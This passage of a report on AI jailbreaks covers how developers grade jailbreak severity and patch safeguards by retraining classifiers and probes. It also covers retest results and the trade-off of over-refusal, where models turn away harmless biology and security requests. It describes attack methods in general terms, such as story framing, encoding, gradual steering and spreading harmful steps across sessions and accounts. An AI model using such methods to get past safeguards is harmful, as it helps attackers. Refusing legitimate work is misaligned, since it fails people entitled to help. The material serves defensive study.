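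The baseline also rises over time. If developers measure only the risk that a model adds to what already exists, the total can grow gradually without any one model appearing responsible, a danger that Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep". Suppose each new model, once jailbroken, lets attackers do 20% more than the best alternative available at the time. Reviewers might reasonably call each gain small, but after ten models attackers could do about six times as much as at the start (1.2^10 ≈ 6.2).

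A fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do at the end of 2025, would make that growth visible, but it would also go out of date. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an advanced capability today may become ordinary defensive practice later, and that old flaws get repaired. A jailbreak that lets a model find the Log4Shell vulnerability, for example, would always be rated severe. The Forum also warns that a developer held to a fixed standard could fall behind competitors with weaker safeguards. It considers the choice of baseline an open question.

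Reviewers can use both baselines. The moving baseline is better for deciding which jailbreak a developer should fix first, because it shows where a fix would take something away from attackers. But it doesn't reliably show whether the world is getting more dangerous. To track that, a government could rescore a sample of jailbreaks each year against a fixed baseline and publish the trend.

A third baseline is the same model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues used it when they compared the answers their testers got about weapons with those of an undefended model. This comparison doesn't depend on what other companies have released, so it is a good measure of how badly the safeguards failed. It doesn't show how much an attacker gained, because the undefended model might offer little that isn't available elsewhere.

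### Other ways to grade a jailbreak

A week before Anthropic published its scale, CNAS proposed that the US government judge jailbreaks on four axes. Universality is the range of requests and domains a jailbreak covers. Depth is whether it works for a single question, a longer conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting content is, and diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the method.

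The security firm 0DIN uses a third system to rank the jailbreaks that researchers submit. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and companies a jailbreak affects, how many subjects it works on and how dangerous the answers are.

| What reviewers consider | Anthropic's CJS | CNAS | 0DIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger of the output | Capability gain | Unlocks | Dangerousness |
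| Range of requests | Breadth, within hacking | Universality, within and across domains | Flexibility across subjects |
| Length of the task | No separate score | Depth | Not a factor |
| How easily others can get it | Discoverability | Diffusion | Not a factor |
| Skill needed to use it | Ease of weaponization | Partly in diffusion | Not a factor |
| Number of models affected | No separate score | No separate axis | Breadth of impact |
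| Result | Five levels | A judgement, with no formula | 0 to 10 |

Depth is the most useful addition. The British AI Security Institute's jailbreak of Fable 5 got answers to single questions within hours but worked only sometimes on tasks with several steps. CNAS's axes would record that difference directly. Under CJS, reviewers would have to account for it when scoring capability gain or ease of weaponization, and two teams might do so differently. But CNAS doesn't say how to combine its four axes, so officials could agree on all of them and still disagree about whether the jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

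Of the three systems, only 0DIN's raises the score when a jailbreak affects several companies. The draft CJS scale could lower the score in that case.

### What the scoring of software flaws can teach

Security teams have used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) for about two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. According to grokify's *CVSS*, a score of 9 or more is critical. The basic ratings cover how an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard it is to exploit, and what it does to the secrecy, accuracy and availability of data. They don't depend on whether the attacker could do the same damage another way, so a flaw's basic score doesn't fall as attackers' other tools improve.

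According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), the designers of the current version sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups and had experts compare the groups, rather than simply adding up the ratings. They used the comparisons to rank the groups from least to most severe, then asked experts where to draw the lines between low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic and its partners could do the same with much less work, because if each CJS axis had five steps, there would be only 625 combinations (5^4). Experts might find, for example, that no amount of publicity makes a trivial capability gain as serious as a secret jailbreak that produces expert-level attacks. A simple sum can't express that, except when the gain is exactly zero.

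Even a carefully built severity score can mislead people about what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a critique of Anthropic's proposal, cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than choosing at random. One reason is that the score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a method that considers more of the circumstances.

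CJS has the same gap, since none of its four scores depends on whether anyone is using the jailbreak. Yet when Anthropic outlined the scale in June, its example of the most severe class was a jailbreak that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Reviewers could raise the level when a jailbreak is in use, but a developer with 30 days of logs could often check for use directly, so active use should have its own score.

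Resilient Cyber also objects that the scale ignores where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot is much less dangerous than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers, even if the same prompt jailbroke both. This is a strong objection for a business deciding how to protect its own systems. It matters less for the misuse that Anthropic designed the scale to measure, where the attacker opens an account, supplies the tools and points the model at somebody else's network. The danger then depends mainly on the model's ability.

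### Who gives the grade?

The rule against lowering a level applies only after the developer has chosen the four scores, so a developer that wanted a low grade could get one without breaking the rule. It could decide that existing tools already offer the same capability, give capability gain a zero and stop there. Capability gain has the most influence on the result, and it also depends most on the developer's own tests of other companies' models.

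A shared scale would at least narrow the disputes over severity that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe. An outsider who disagreed with a severity level could point to a particular score and ask which tools the developer had used for comparison, but only if the developer published the scores and the comparison along with the level.

CNAS wants two government bodies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, to reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants of it, test it on models from across the industry and then judge its severity. This would remove the developer's conflict of interest and reveal jailbreaks that affect several companies' models. But officials would have to do difficult technical work quickly, and they would still need the developer's logs to find out whether anyone had used the jailbreak.

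Resilient Cyber would prefer a standards group, and suggests combining Anthropic's work with the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader project at the security nonprofit OWASP. Otherwise, it warns, each developer and regulator may invent its own scale, leaving everyone else to translate between them. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the OWASP project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the National Security Agency.

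The industry has instead moved towards a scale run by its own trade body. In November, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It would grade jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble Anthropic's first three axes. If the Forum adopts the system, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be more likely to describe the same jailbreak in the same terms, but the grading wouldn't be independent, since the Forum's members build the models.

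### Why biology needs a different scale

Anthropic has not published an equivalent of CJS for biology. In a 2025 safeguards document, Anthropic singled out "highly effective universal jailbreaks", which extract detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on most questions in a domain. This definition sets a single threshold, so it doesn't help reviewers rank the jailbreaks that fall short of it.

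*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes 0DIN's tests for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological threats, which rate from 0 to 100 how much prohibited content an answer contains. The anthrax test looks for particular technical content, and 0DIN accepts a jailbreak for its bounty if the answer scores at least 70%. A test like this is quick, and any two reviewers will get the same result. But it checks only for expected details, so an answer could score well and still contain an error that would make the procedure fail.

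Developers couldn't simply apply CJS to biology either. A jailbreak scores high on capability gain only if it helps experts as well as novices, which is a sensible way to separate serious hacking help from tutorials. In biology, however, one of the main fears is that a model will guide an untrained person through work that experts can already do. A jailbreak that made this possible might score low on capability gain, even though the safeguards are meant to prevent it.

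The Log4Shell reasoning is also less reassuring in biology. An old software flaw is less dangerous to find partly because defenders have had years to fix it. People can't patch themselves against a pathogen in the same way, and vaccines take time to develop and distribute. If several models began explaining how to make a pathogen, the capability gain from jailbreaking the next model would fall to zero, but the danger to the public would remain. A biology scale would therefore need a fixed baseline much more than a hacking scale does.

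## How is a jailbreak patched?

Developers usually patch a jailbreak by retraining a classifier to recognise it, which can take only a few hours. If that isn't enough, they may have to redesign the classifiers or train the model itself to refuse more reliably, which takes weeks or months. Any of these repairs can also block harmless requests, so developers have to measure both how many attacks a patch stops and how many honest users it affects.

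### From a report to a patch

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published parts of their patching procedures, and the two accounts are fairly consistent. Suppose a researcher reports a prompt that gets a model to help with hacking by presenting the request as part of a story. Staff first have to reproduce the jailbreak. A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so they need to run it repeatedly to find out how often it works and which safeguards it gets past. OpenAI asks outside testers to submit the full record of each attack so that its staff can do this.

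The report may contain only one working prompt, and a classifier trained on that prompt alone might recognise little else. Developers can therefore have a language model write variants, a technique called jailbreak proliferation. The model summarises how the original prompt works, then writes new prompts that apply the same approach to other harmful requests. In this example, the variants would all be stories, with different plots and different hidden requests.

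The developer then trains the classifier on the variants together with harmless examples. If every story in the training data concealed a request for hacking help, the classifier could get a perfect score by blocking all stories. To patch the storytelling jailbreak, a developer would therefore want plenty of harmless thrillers about hackers in the data. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes generating examples of three kinds of use: prohibited uses, uses that bear on weapons but might be permitted, and uses that are clearly fine.

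The retrained classifier scores each exchange, and the developer has to choose the score at which it blocks. Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold so that the classifier would block 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations from which researchers had filtered out inappropriate material. With 100,000 conversations, for example, a developer would rank them by score and place the threshold just below the hundredth highest.

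A developer can use the same method to keep a patch from blocking more harmless requests than the old classifier did. But if the patched classifier rates all requests as more likely to be harmful, the developer has to raise the threshold to keep the block rate at 0.1%, and some harmful requests that the old classifier caught will get through.

Developers run regression tests, in which they try old jailbreaks on the new classifier. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives an example from before the release of Claude Opus 4. The company had collected attacks that drew detailed answers from an early version of its system. The previous classifiers blocked 93.1% of them, and the new ones blocked 98.3%. The overall rate can rise even if the new classifiers miss a few attacks that the old ones caught, so staff also need to compare the results attack by attack.

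Test collections never contain everything that real users ask, so a developer can first run a new classifier on live traffic, where it scores every exchange but blocks nothing, and count how many it would have blocked. Cunningham and colleagues did this throughout December 2025 on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. A developer dealing with a public jailbreak can't wait a month, so an urgent patch is likely to go live with less evidence about false positives.

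Finally, the developer switches the classifier on. This is easier than distributing an ordinary software update because the model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so users don't have to install anything. A company that fixes a flaw in an office program may wait years for its slowest customers to update.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another one to two hours, but that deploying it sometimes took days. It said it could often resolve a jailbreak within 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but expected to need weeks or months for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness. Its speed depends on how widely known and how effective the jailbreak is, what the repair would cost, and how much the repair would inconvenience legitimate users.

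These delays determine how long attackers can use a public jailbreak. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks for weapons questions to be available on 10 to 20 percent of days, or fewer. Twenty percent would be 73 days a year. A developer would reach that figure if a new jailbreak became public every 50 days and each took ten days to patch. If the developer patched each one in one day, attackers would have a working public jailbreak for about a week a year.

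### Why this differs from fixing a line of code

A programmer who finds the faulty line in a program can often see why the program misbehaved, correct the line and confirm that the same input no longer causes the fault. A classifier has no such line, because its behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical settings that training adjusts together, and no single setting corresponds to the jailbreak. Retraining changes many settings at once, so nobody can work out in advance how the classifier will treat every other request, and the developer has to measure it.

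A patch's effectiveness is also measured as a rate. Anthropic said the classifier it built for Fable 5 in June 2026 blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. A password check that rejected wrong passwords only 99% of the time would need to be fixed again, because an intruder could keep trying. If each jailbreak attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99^100). In practice, attempts aren't independent, and a hundred blocked requests would probably draw attention to the account. But the patch relies on this monitoring to stop repeated attempts, while a properly repaired password check would reject every wrong password without it.

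A classifier also doesn't fix the weakness in the model. Even if the classifier blocks the storytelling prompt, the model would still answer it, and the answer would reach the user if the classifier stopped running. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 report that if its answer classifiers were down and the model answered harmful requests as a result, the company would treat this as somewhat like a period with a universal jailbreak available, although worse.

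### Rapid Response

The method of generating variants and retraining comes from *Rapid Response*, published in November 2024. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) noted that attackers had publicly broken even strong defences within hours of their release. They proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing only a few examples, rather than rely on a defence that resists every attack.

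To test this, they used six attack strategies, such as encoding a request or steering a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. They ran these against three models: GPT-4o and two small, openly available ones, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. A classifier in front of each model read the user's prompt. The researchers then gave the defenders one successful attack from each strategy, had a language model write 1,000 variants per strategy, and compared five ways of using them:

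- retraining the classifier on the variants;
- writing search patterns that match the text of known attacks;
- training a much simpler classifier on a numerical summary of each prompt;
- showing the existing classifier the five most similar known attacks alongside each new prompt;
- adding a piece of text to the user's prompt that neutralises the attack.

Retraining worked best. It reduced the success rate by 99.6% when attackers used the same strategies to make new requests, and by 93.6% when they altered those strategies in ways new to the defence, such as by using a different code. If 500 attacks of each kind had succeeded before the patch, about 2 of the first kind and 32 of the second would still succeed afterwards. The second result matters more, because an attacker whose prompt stops working will usually change it before giving up.

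The search patterns were nearly as quick to learn from a single example, but they lost much more of their effect against altered attacks. The researcher who found that his old prompts still worked on Claude argued that a simple blocklist would have stopped them. It probably would have stopped those exact prompts, but it too would have been much less effective against rewritten versions.

Most of the benefit came from having many variants. When Peng and colleagues retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and altered strategies. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. The choice of model used to write the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, and a stronger model didn't always produce a better defence. This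 helps developers, because generating more text is easier than obtaining a better model.

The retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before, because the researchers set its threshold to match the original refusal rate. But they took the harmless requests for both training and testing from WildChat, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations. They acknowledge that the classifier may have partly learned to recognize WildChat conversations. A biologist whose questions look nothing like those conversations might have noticed a larger increase in refusals.

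The models' age limits what the percentages can show about current systems. The same small classifier from 2024 guarded all three models and did not check their answers. The attackers also wanted harmful replies in a chat, not help with a hacking task that runs for hundreds of steps. A weak classifier makes many mistakes that are easy to correct, so its first patch can improve it dramatically. Jailbreaks that get past today's safeguards have already survived years of patching, so there is less reason to expect that a patch using one example and 1,000 variants will stop 99.6% of them. The finding that variants improve a patch seems more likely to hold, since it doesn't depend on how weak the classifier was initially.

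Anthropic adopted the method and tested it in 2025 on about 16,000 prompts that human testers had written while attacking its first classifiers. It divided the prompts in half by date and trained a classifier on variants of the earlier half. The success rate of the later half then fell from 11% to 0.53%. This result is more persuasive than the original experiment because human attackers had come up with the later prompts themselves, not designed them as variants of the earlier ones.

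Even so, the people who wrote the later prompts were attacking the old classifier, so they had no chance to learn what the patched one blocked and work around it. Peng and colleagues raise a similar concern that attackers who know how a developer responds to jailbreaks could look for methods that the response handles badly, such as jailbreaks that are hard for a language model to imitate.

Anthropic's test also showed an unwanted increase in the share of graduate-level biology questions that the classifier blocked, from 17.9% to 21.5% of the set. Anthropic thought it could probably reduce this by adding more harmless advanced biology to the training data. A collection of everyday conversations would be unlikely to include such specialised questions, so testing on one could miss the increase.

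The method also does nothing until someone notices the jailbreak. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate when a single answer can cause substantial harm.

### When more examples don't help

Retraining can't fix a classifier that doesn't receive the information it needs. Anthropic's first answer classifier didn't receive the prompt, so more training examples wouldn't have enabled it to decode replies written in code words, and Cunningham and colleagues had to change the design.

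Once one classifier judged the prompt and answer together, the developers looked for ways to screen traffic with less computation. They tried a smaller classifier, which forwarded about 10% of exchanges for further screening, before settling on the probe. The table compares all four versions in a bounty with eight questions about weapons. An attack counts as a high-risk find if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the questions.

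| System | High-risk finds | Attack queries | Finds per 1,000 queries | Blocks per 100 million exchanges | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompt and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 73,000 | 100 |
| Answer judged together with prompt | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 38,000 | 150 |
| Two-stage screening | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 36,000 | 28 |
| Two-stage screening with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 50,000 | 3.5 |

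Judging the answer together with the prompt appears to have halved the rate of high-risk finds, from 0.0187 to 0.0089 per 1,000 queries, but the second figure is based on only two finds. The newer system received about a quarter of the two systems' combined queries, so even if both were equally hard to break, it would have had two or fewer of the 15 finds about 25% of the time. The evidence is stronger when the three newer systems are combined. They had 8 finds in 993,000 queries, and luck alone would produce a gap that large between their rate and the older system's less than 5% of the time.

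This calculation treats each query as a separate trial, although one person may send thousands while developing a single attack. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards before testing the two-stage system. The redesign probably made universal jailbreaks harder to find, but the counts are too small to show which of the three newer systems is most robust.

Complete successes also became rarer and took longer. Four attacks on the old system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours by the attackers' own estimates. Once a classifier judged answers together with prompts, only one attack did so, and it took 100 hours. No one in the bounty got all eight answers from either two-stage system. However, a skilled attacker could still make serious progress in less than a working week. The high-risk finds in the version without a probe took an average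 of 33 hours, and the only one in the final version took 30.

According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers who weren't part of the bounty found universal jailbreaks for two-stage screening without a probe, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. This finding doesn't concern the final version, but it shows that a bounty with the same format had already missed universal jailbreaks.

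### How the probe works

At every token, the probe multiplies each of the model's activations by a number it learned in training and adds up the results. A high total means that the text looks harmful:

z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

The a's are the activations, the w's are the learned weights and b is a constant. A single odd word can briefly raise z, so the researchers averaged z over 16 tokens during training. In live use, the system keeps a running average instead.

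Training a probe to detect harm while the model is still writing is difficult because the training data labels only complete exchanges, and a harmful answer may begin with the same polite paragraph as a harmless one. If half of the examples that begin with that paragraph turn out to be harmful, an ordinary training method would push the probe to rate the paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues used a method that gives most weight to the points where the probe rates harm as most likely. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without a penalty, and raise its rating when the harmful part appears.

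When the probe passes an exchange to the full classifier, the system combines their scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the system blocks any answer that scores above zero, and the probe scores an answer at 3 while the classifier scores it at −1. The final score is 1.2, so the system blocks the answer, which the classifier alone would have allowed.

The two detectors seem to make different mistakes. On a set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than the scores of two ordinary classifiers did. The probe and a small classifier together also let fewer attacks through than two ordinary classifiers, even though the probe uses almost no computation. For one open model from Google, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier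 needs about 8 billion.

The drawback of a probe is that it works on only one model. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model because the same request produces different activity in each. A developer therefore has to patch the probe again for every model it sells, whereas a patch to a classifier that reads text can carry over to the next model with little change. OpenAI didn't fit activation classifiers to Luna, the smallest GPT-5.6 model.

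### How many exchanges does a classifier block?

Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's block rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the first classifiers in 2025. In 100 million exchanges, the final system would block 50,000, compared with 380,000 for the first classifiers. This large improvement for users is one reason the system was practical to run on ordinary traffic.

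The redesign explains only part of this drop. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design blocked only 0.073% of live traffic, or 73,000 exchanges in 100 million, so most of the fall from 380,000 must have come from other changes, perhaps better training data or a different threshold. The final system blocks about a third fewer exchanges than that version. But it blocks 14,000 more per 100 million than two-stage screening without a probe, so the last step in the redesign greatly reduced computing but made things slightly worse for users.

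Some of the 50,000 blocked exchanges were presumably attempts to get help with weapons, so none of these figures is a count of mistakes. A developer would have to review a sample of the blocked exchanges to estimate how many were mistakes.

### Training the model to refuse

Developers can also repair the model itself, so that it refuses even when no classifier blocks the request. They use automated attackers to write jailbreaks, then train the model to refuse the harmful requests inside them while still answering harmless ones. OpenAI has trained one such attacker, GPT-Red, to discover new attack strategies by itself.

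OpenAI put much more effort into training GPT-6 Astra itself to refuse jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of attacks in the cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The margin of error, a few percentage points either way, is too small to explain the difference. The change was even greater in biology, where Sol refused 5.8% of one set of high-risk requests and Astra refused 97.3%.

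These comparisons make the older model look worse than it would on other attacks, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to beat earlier GPT models. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it hadn't used in training, to check that Astra hadn't just learned to recognise its training data. That makes memorisation a less likely explanation, but it doesn't remove the bias against the older models. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that could adjust their approach over several turns, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

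A model that refuses more reliably is useful even alongside good classifiers, provided that the model and the classifiers fail on different requests. OpenAI says it trains its models' refusals in biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. In cybersecurity, the two GPT-5.6 checks seemed to miss mostly the same cases, so a third safeguard that misses different cases would be particularly valuable.

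Training a new model is too slow for an emergency. Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6, and its training also changed how it codes, reasons and answers medical questions, so OpenAI had to test all of that again before release. A developer can replace a classifier without changing the model, so it makes sense to block a new jailbreak with a classifier first and then train the next model to resist it.

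OpenAI reports that before it launched GPT-5.6, the best universal jailbreak from its automated search worked on 10% of a set of hacking tasks with the safeguards switched on. After further changes to the safeguards, the same jailbreak worked on none. When OpenAI tested Astra, it retried its collection of old jailbreaks and found no significant loss of protection. But a search for new methods found more jailbreaks that got help with exploits, which OpenAI also had to patch.

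### Who pays for a stricter boundary?

A developer can always block more jailbreaks by making its model refuse more of everything, so a refusal rate for jailbreaks means little without the rate for harmless requests. OpenAI admits that broader refusal may explain some of the results for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Astra. Luna refused 87.5% of the cybersecurity jailbreaks, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol, but it also tends to refuse legitimate requests.

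OpenAI had the biosecurity organisation SecureBio test Astra on biology requests with its safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, compared with 99% for Sol. Astra's safeguards therefore missed about half as many harmful requests as Sol's and turned away nearly five times as many harmless ones.

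Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends heavily on what share of requests are harmful. If one in a hundred is harmful, then in 100,000 biology requests Astra's safeguards would stop about 167 more harmful ones than Sol's and turn away about 3,700 more harmless ones, or 22 for each additional harmful request stopped. If only one in 10,000 is harmful, that ratio rises to about 2,200. Even that could be justified if the harmful request might help someone start an epidemic and the harmless ones are mostly homework. It is harder to justify if many of the people turned away are working on vaccines.

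OpenAI's own tests found a smaller effect on harmless requests. In its biology tests, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of them and Sol 1.1%. In its tests across a wider range of subjects, Astra refused harmless requests less often than earlier models did. The extra refusals therefore seem to mainly affect people who work in sensitive fields, and an average over all users would hide them.

Developers have some ways to reduce the burden on legitimate users. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary that it applies only to accounts it considers higher risk. This tightens the rules for suspicious users without affecting everyone else, but it doesn't apply to attackers whose accounts look ordinary. Developers can also make mistaken blocks less disruptive. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked GPT-5.6 request on a less capable model, and Anthropic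 similarly passes flagged Fable 5 requests to an older model. This is enough for a student with a simple question, but not for a security professional who needs the stronger model.

Developers can also use the patching procedure to loosen safeguards. When Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology safeguards in August, it revised its written list of permitted and forbidden topics, asked experts for feedback and prepared new training data. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still blocked harmful and dual-use research. Biologists waited about two months after the launch for this correction, whereas Anthropic had a new classifier for the jailbreak reported in June ready within three weeks of the government's order.

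## Do patches hold, and what is left when they do not?

A patch usually stops the attack that prompted it. It is much less likely to stop a skilled attacker who can switch methods, and it can't undo harm done before it was ready, so developers also need ways to limit what someone can do with a jailbreak that still works.

### What the retests found

In April 2026, testers at the British AI Security Institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. According to OpenAI's system card, the jailbreak got forbidden answers to every malicious hacking question OpenAI had supplied, and it also worked in long sessions where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version OpenAI gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't verify the final fix.

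A test on a wrongly configured system cannot show whether a patch works on the version customers use, because the configuration may be what made the attack fail or succeed. OpenAI therefore launched GPT-5.5 without outside confirmation that it had fixed the institute's jailbreak. It reported that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak from its other outside testers, but it already knew about those attacks when it settled on the final safeguards.

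In each round of testing GPT-5.6, the institute reported jailbreaks and OpenAI strengthened the safeguards before the institute attacked again. The institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round. Because each round after the first tested a system that OpenAI had just patched, these results are the best public evidence on whether patches hold against an expert who can adapt, and they are discouraging. They would be less discouraging if each new jailbreak took much longer to find than the last, but OpenAI reports only that the institute often needed hours.

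Four private companies also attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards, starting on 3 June, and OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before the launch on 9 July. OpenAI also worked to block the institute's jailbreaks, but the institute still expected to be able to break the safeguards after that work.

OpenAI's own before-and-after figures look much better. Its best automated attack solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks with blocking switched off, 10.0% with the original safeguards, and none after OpenAI patched them. The original safeguards had already stopped about seven-eighths of the attack's successes. But a score of zero doesn't prove that the attack can never work. If the test had 300 tasks, for example, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% by the rule of three. OpenAI also reran the same attack after the patch, so the result doesn't show what an attacker would have achieved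 by changing the attack.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against old jailbreaks, systematic variations on them and new methods. According to the model's system card, neither the old hacking jailbreaks nor the variations produced any qualifying exploits on ExploitBench, a test in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. Only the searches for new techniques turned up more working jailbreaks.

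| Retest | Could the attacker change methods? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, British institute | Yes | No valid result, because of the configuration problem |
| GPT-5.6, British institute | Yes | Universal jailbreaks in every round |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best automated attack | No | Success fell from 10.0% to 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, old jailbreaks | No | No qualifying exploits |
| GPT-6 Astra, variations on old jailbreaks | Only within known methods | No working exploits |
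| GPT-6 Astra, search for new methods | Yes | More jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block |

The failure of the variations is the most encouraging result, because it suggests that OpenAI's patches now cover more than the exact prompts it has seen. But the test counted only finished exploits, so a jailbreak that got the model to do half the work and left the rest to a competent hacker might have counted as a failure. The new jailbreaks may also be harder for outside attackers to find, because much of OpenAI's internal testing relied on access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safety rules, which outsiders don't have.

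There is less evidence from after release. In July, Pliny claimed to have a jailbreak for all the leading models, which would presumably include GPT-5.6 Sol. Without the method, outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's later changes stopped it.

### Why a patched jailbreak comes back

The simplest reason a patch may not hold is that attackers change the prompt, which made even the best defence in the Rapid Response experiments less effective. Attackers can also keep the wording and divide the work differently. OpenAI's threat model for Astra describes users who spread individually permissible steps over several sessions, accounts, products and tools, and combine them into something harmful. A classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't catch this however many examples the developer trains it on, because no single conversation contains the harmful request.

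Patches also tend to leave the underlying cause in place. Many jailbreaks rely on abilities that customers want, such as playing a role, decoding text or following long, complicated instructions. A developer can't remove these abilities without making the product much less useful, so it trains a classifier to recognise their misuse. Attackers can then look for another way to exploit the same ability.

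A newer model may also lose some of its predecessor's resistance. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 Sol to be less cautious about harmless biology questions, and the share it answered without refusing too much rose from 91.7% for GPT-5.5 to 98.9%. But on the most severe biology requests, the share of safe responses fell from 95.8% to 94.3%, so unsafe responses became about a third more common. These figures are for the model alone, and OpenAI's other safeguards would catch many of the failures. Still, a patch that relied on the old model's refusals could stop working after an upgrade that most users would consider an improvement. A similar loss of resistance may explain why a jailbreak disclosed to Anthropic in July reportedly still worked just before December, although Anthropic had marked it "resolved".

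Finally, the developer may have tested a different version from the one people are using. GPT-5.5's configuration problem is one example, and ordinary product updates create many more chances for a mismatch. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) announced an updated version of Sol for ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July version. A researcher's report that "GPT-5.6 Sol" had been fixed could have been true of one product but not another.

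OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol and Luna the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts, so some patches can protect several models at once. But a method that fools the text classifier on one model is also more likely to fool it on the others.

To confirm a fix, a tester needs to know the exact model version, the product and the safeguard settings. The developer has to repeat its regression tests when any of these change.

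### How much harm gets through before a fix?

A simple formula shows what a developer gains by patching faster:

expected harmful incidents = attempts per day × success rate × days until fixed × chance that a success leads to harm

An attempt here is one person using the jailbreak to seek forbidden help, and it succeeds if the model gives that help. Most successes cause no harm, because the person is only curious, lacks the skill to use the answer, or gives up. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the formula and don't estimate the danger of any real model.

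Suppose someone posts a universal jailbreak online, people try it 500 times a day, 40% of those attempts succeed, and one success in 10,000 leads to a serious incident. That gives 200 successes and 0.02 expected incidents per day.

| Invented example | Two-day fix | Thirty-day fix |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts before the fix | 400 | 6,000 |
| Expected incidents | 0.04 | 0.6 |
| Chance of at least one incident | About 4% | About 45% |
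| Days exposed per year if a new variant appears 10 days after each fix | 61 | 274 |
| Expected incidents per year, with variants | 1.2 | 5.5 |

For a single jailbreak, the slow fix leads to fifteen times as many expected incidents as the fast one. If attackers keep finding variants, the ratio falls to about 4.5, because the fast developer also spends a lot of the year exposed. In this example, a developer that already patches in two days would gain more by making variants harder to find. Doubling the time attackers need from 10 days to 20 would cut its exposure from 61 days a year to 33. Patching in one day instead of two would have almost exactly the same effect, but there is much less room to keep improving a two-day response than the patch itself.

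Even without variants, when a patch is fast, its flaws can cause more incidents than the delay before it. Suppose the two-day patch blocks 99% of the attempts that used to succeed, and people keep trying at the same rate. The remaining 1% would cause about 0.07 expected incidents over the rest of the year, compared with 0.04 before the patch. In practice, the number after the patch would be lower, because most people would stop using a method that nearly always failed, and the developer could ban those who didn't.

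The formula wrongly treats every day as equally dangerous, and the effect of this error depends on the kind of attack. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may need help over many weeks as experiments go wrong. A two-day fix would cut them off near the beginning, so it would be more than fifteen times as good as a thirty-day one. Hacking can be much faster. When the British institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, the model's fastest break-in to a simulated company took under six hours, so an attacker who was ready when the jailbreak appeared could finish well within two days. Attempts also tend to cluster soon after a jailbreak becomes public, so the first few hours matter more than the average day.

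More capable models can also raise the chance that a successful jailbreak leads to harm. GPT-5.5 completed the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 1 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol later completed a 32-step attack of this kind in 7 of 10. These are small samples, and the simulated company had no active defences. But if the chance of real harm also rose sevenfold, OpenAI would have to patch a jailbreak in two days instead of fourteen to keep the expected number of incidents the same.

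### What a safety case adds

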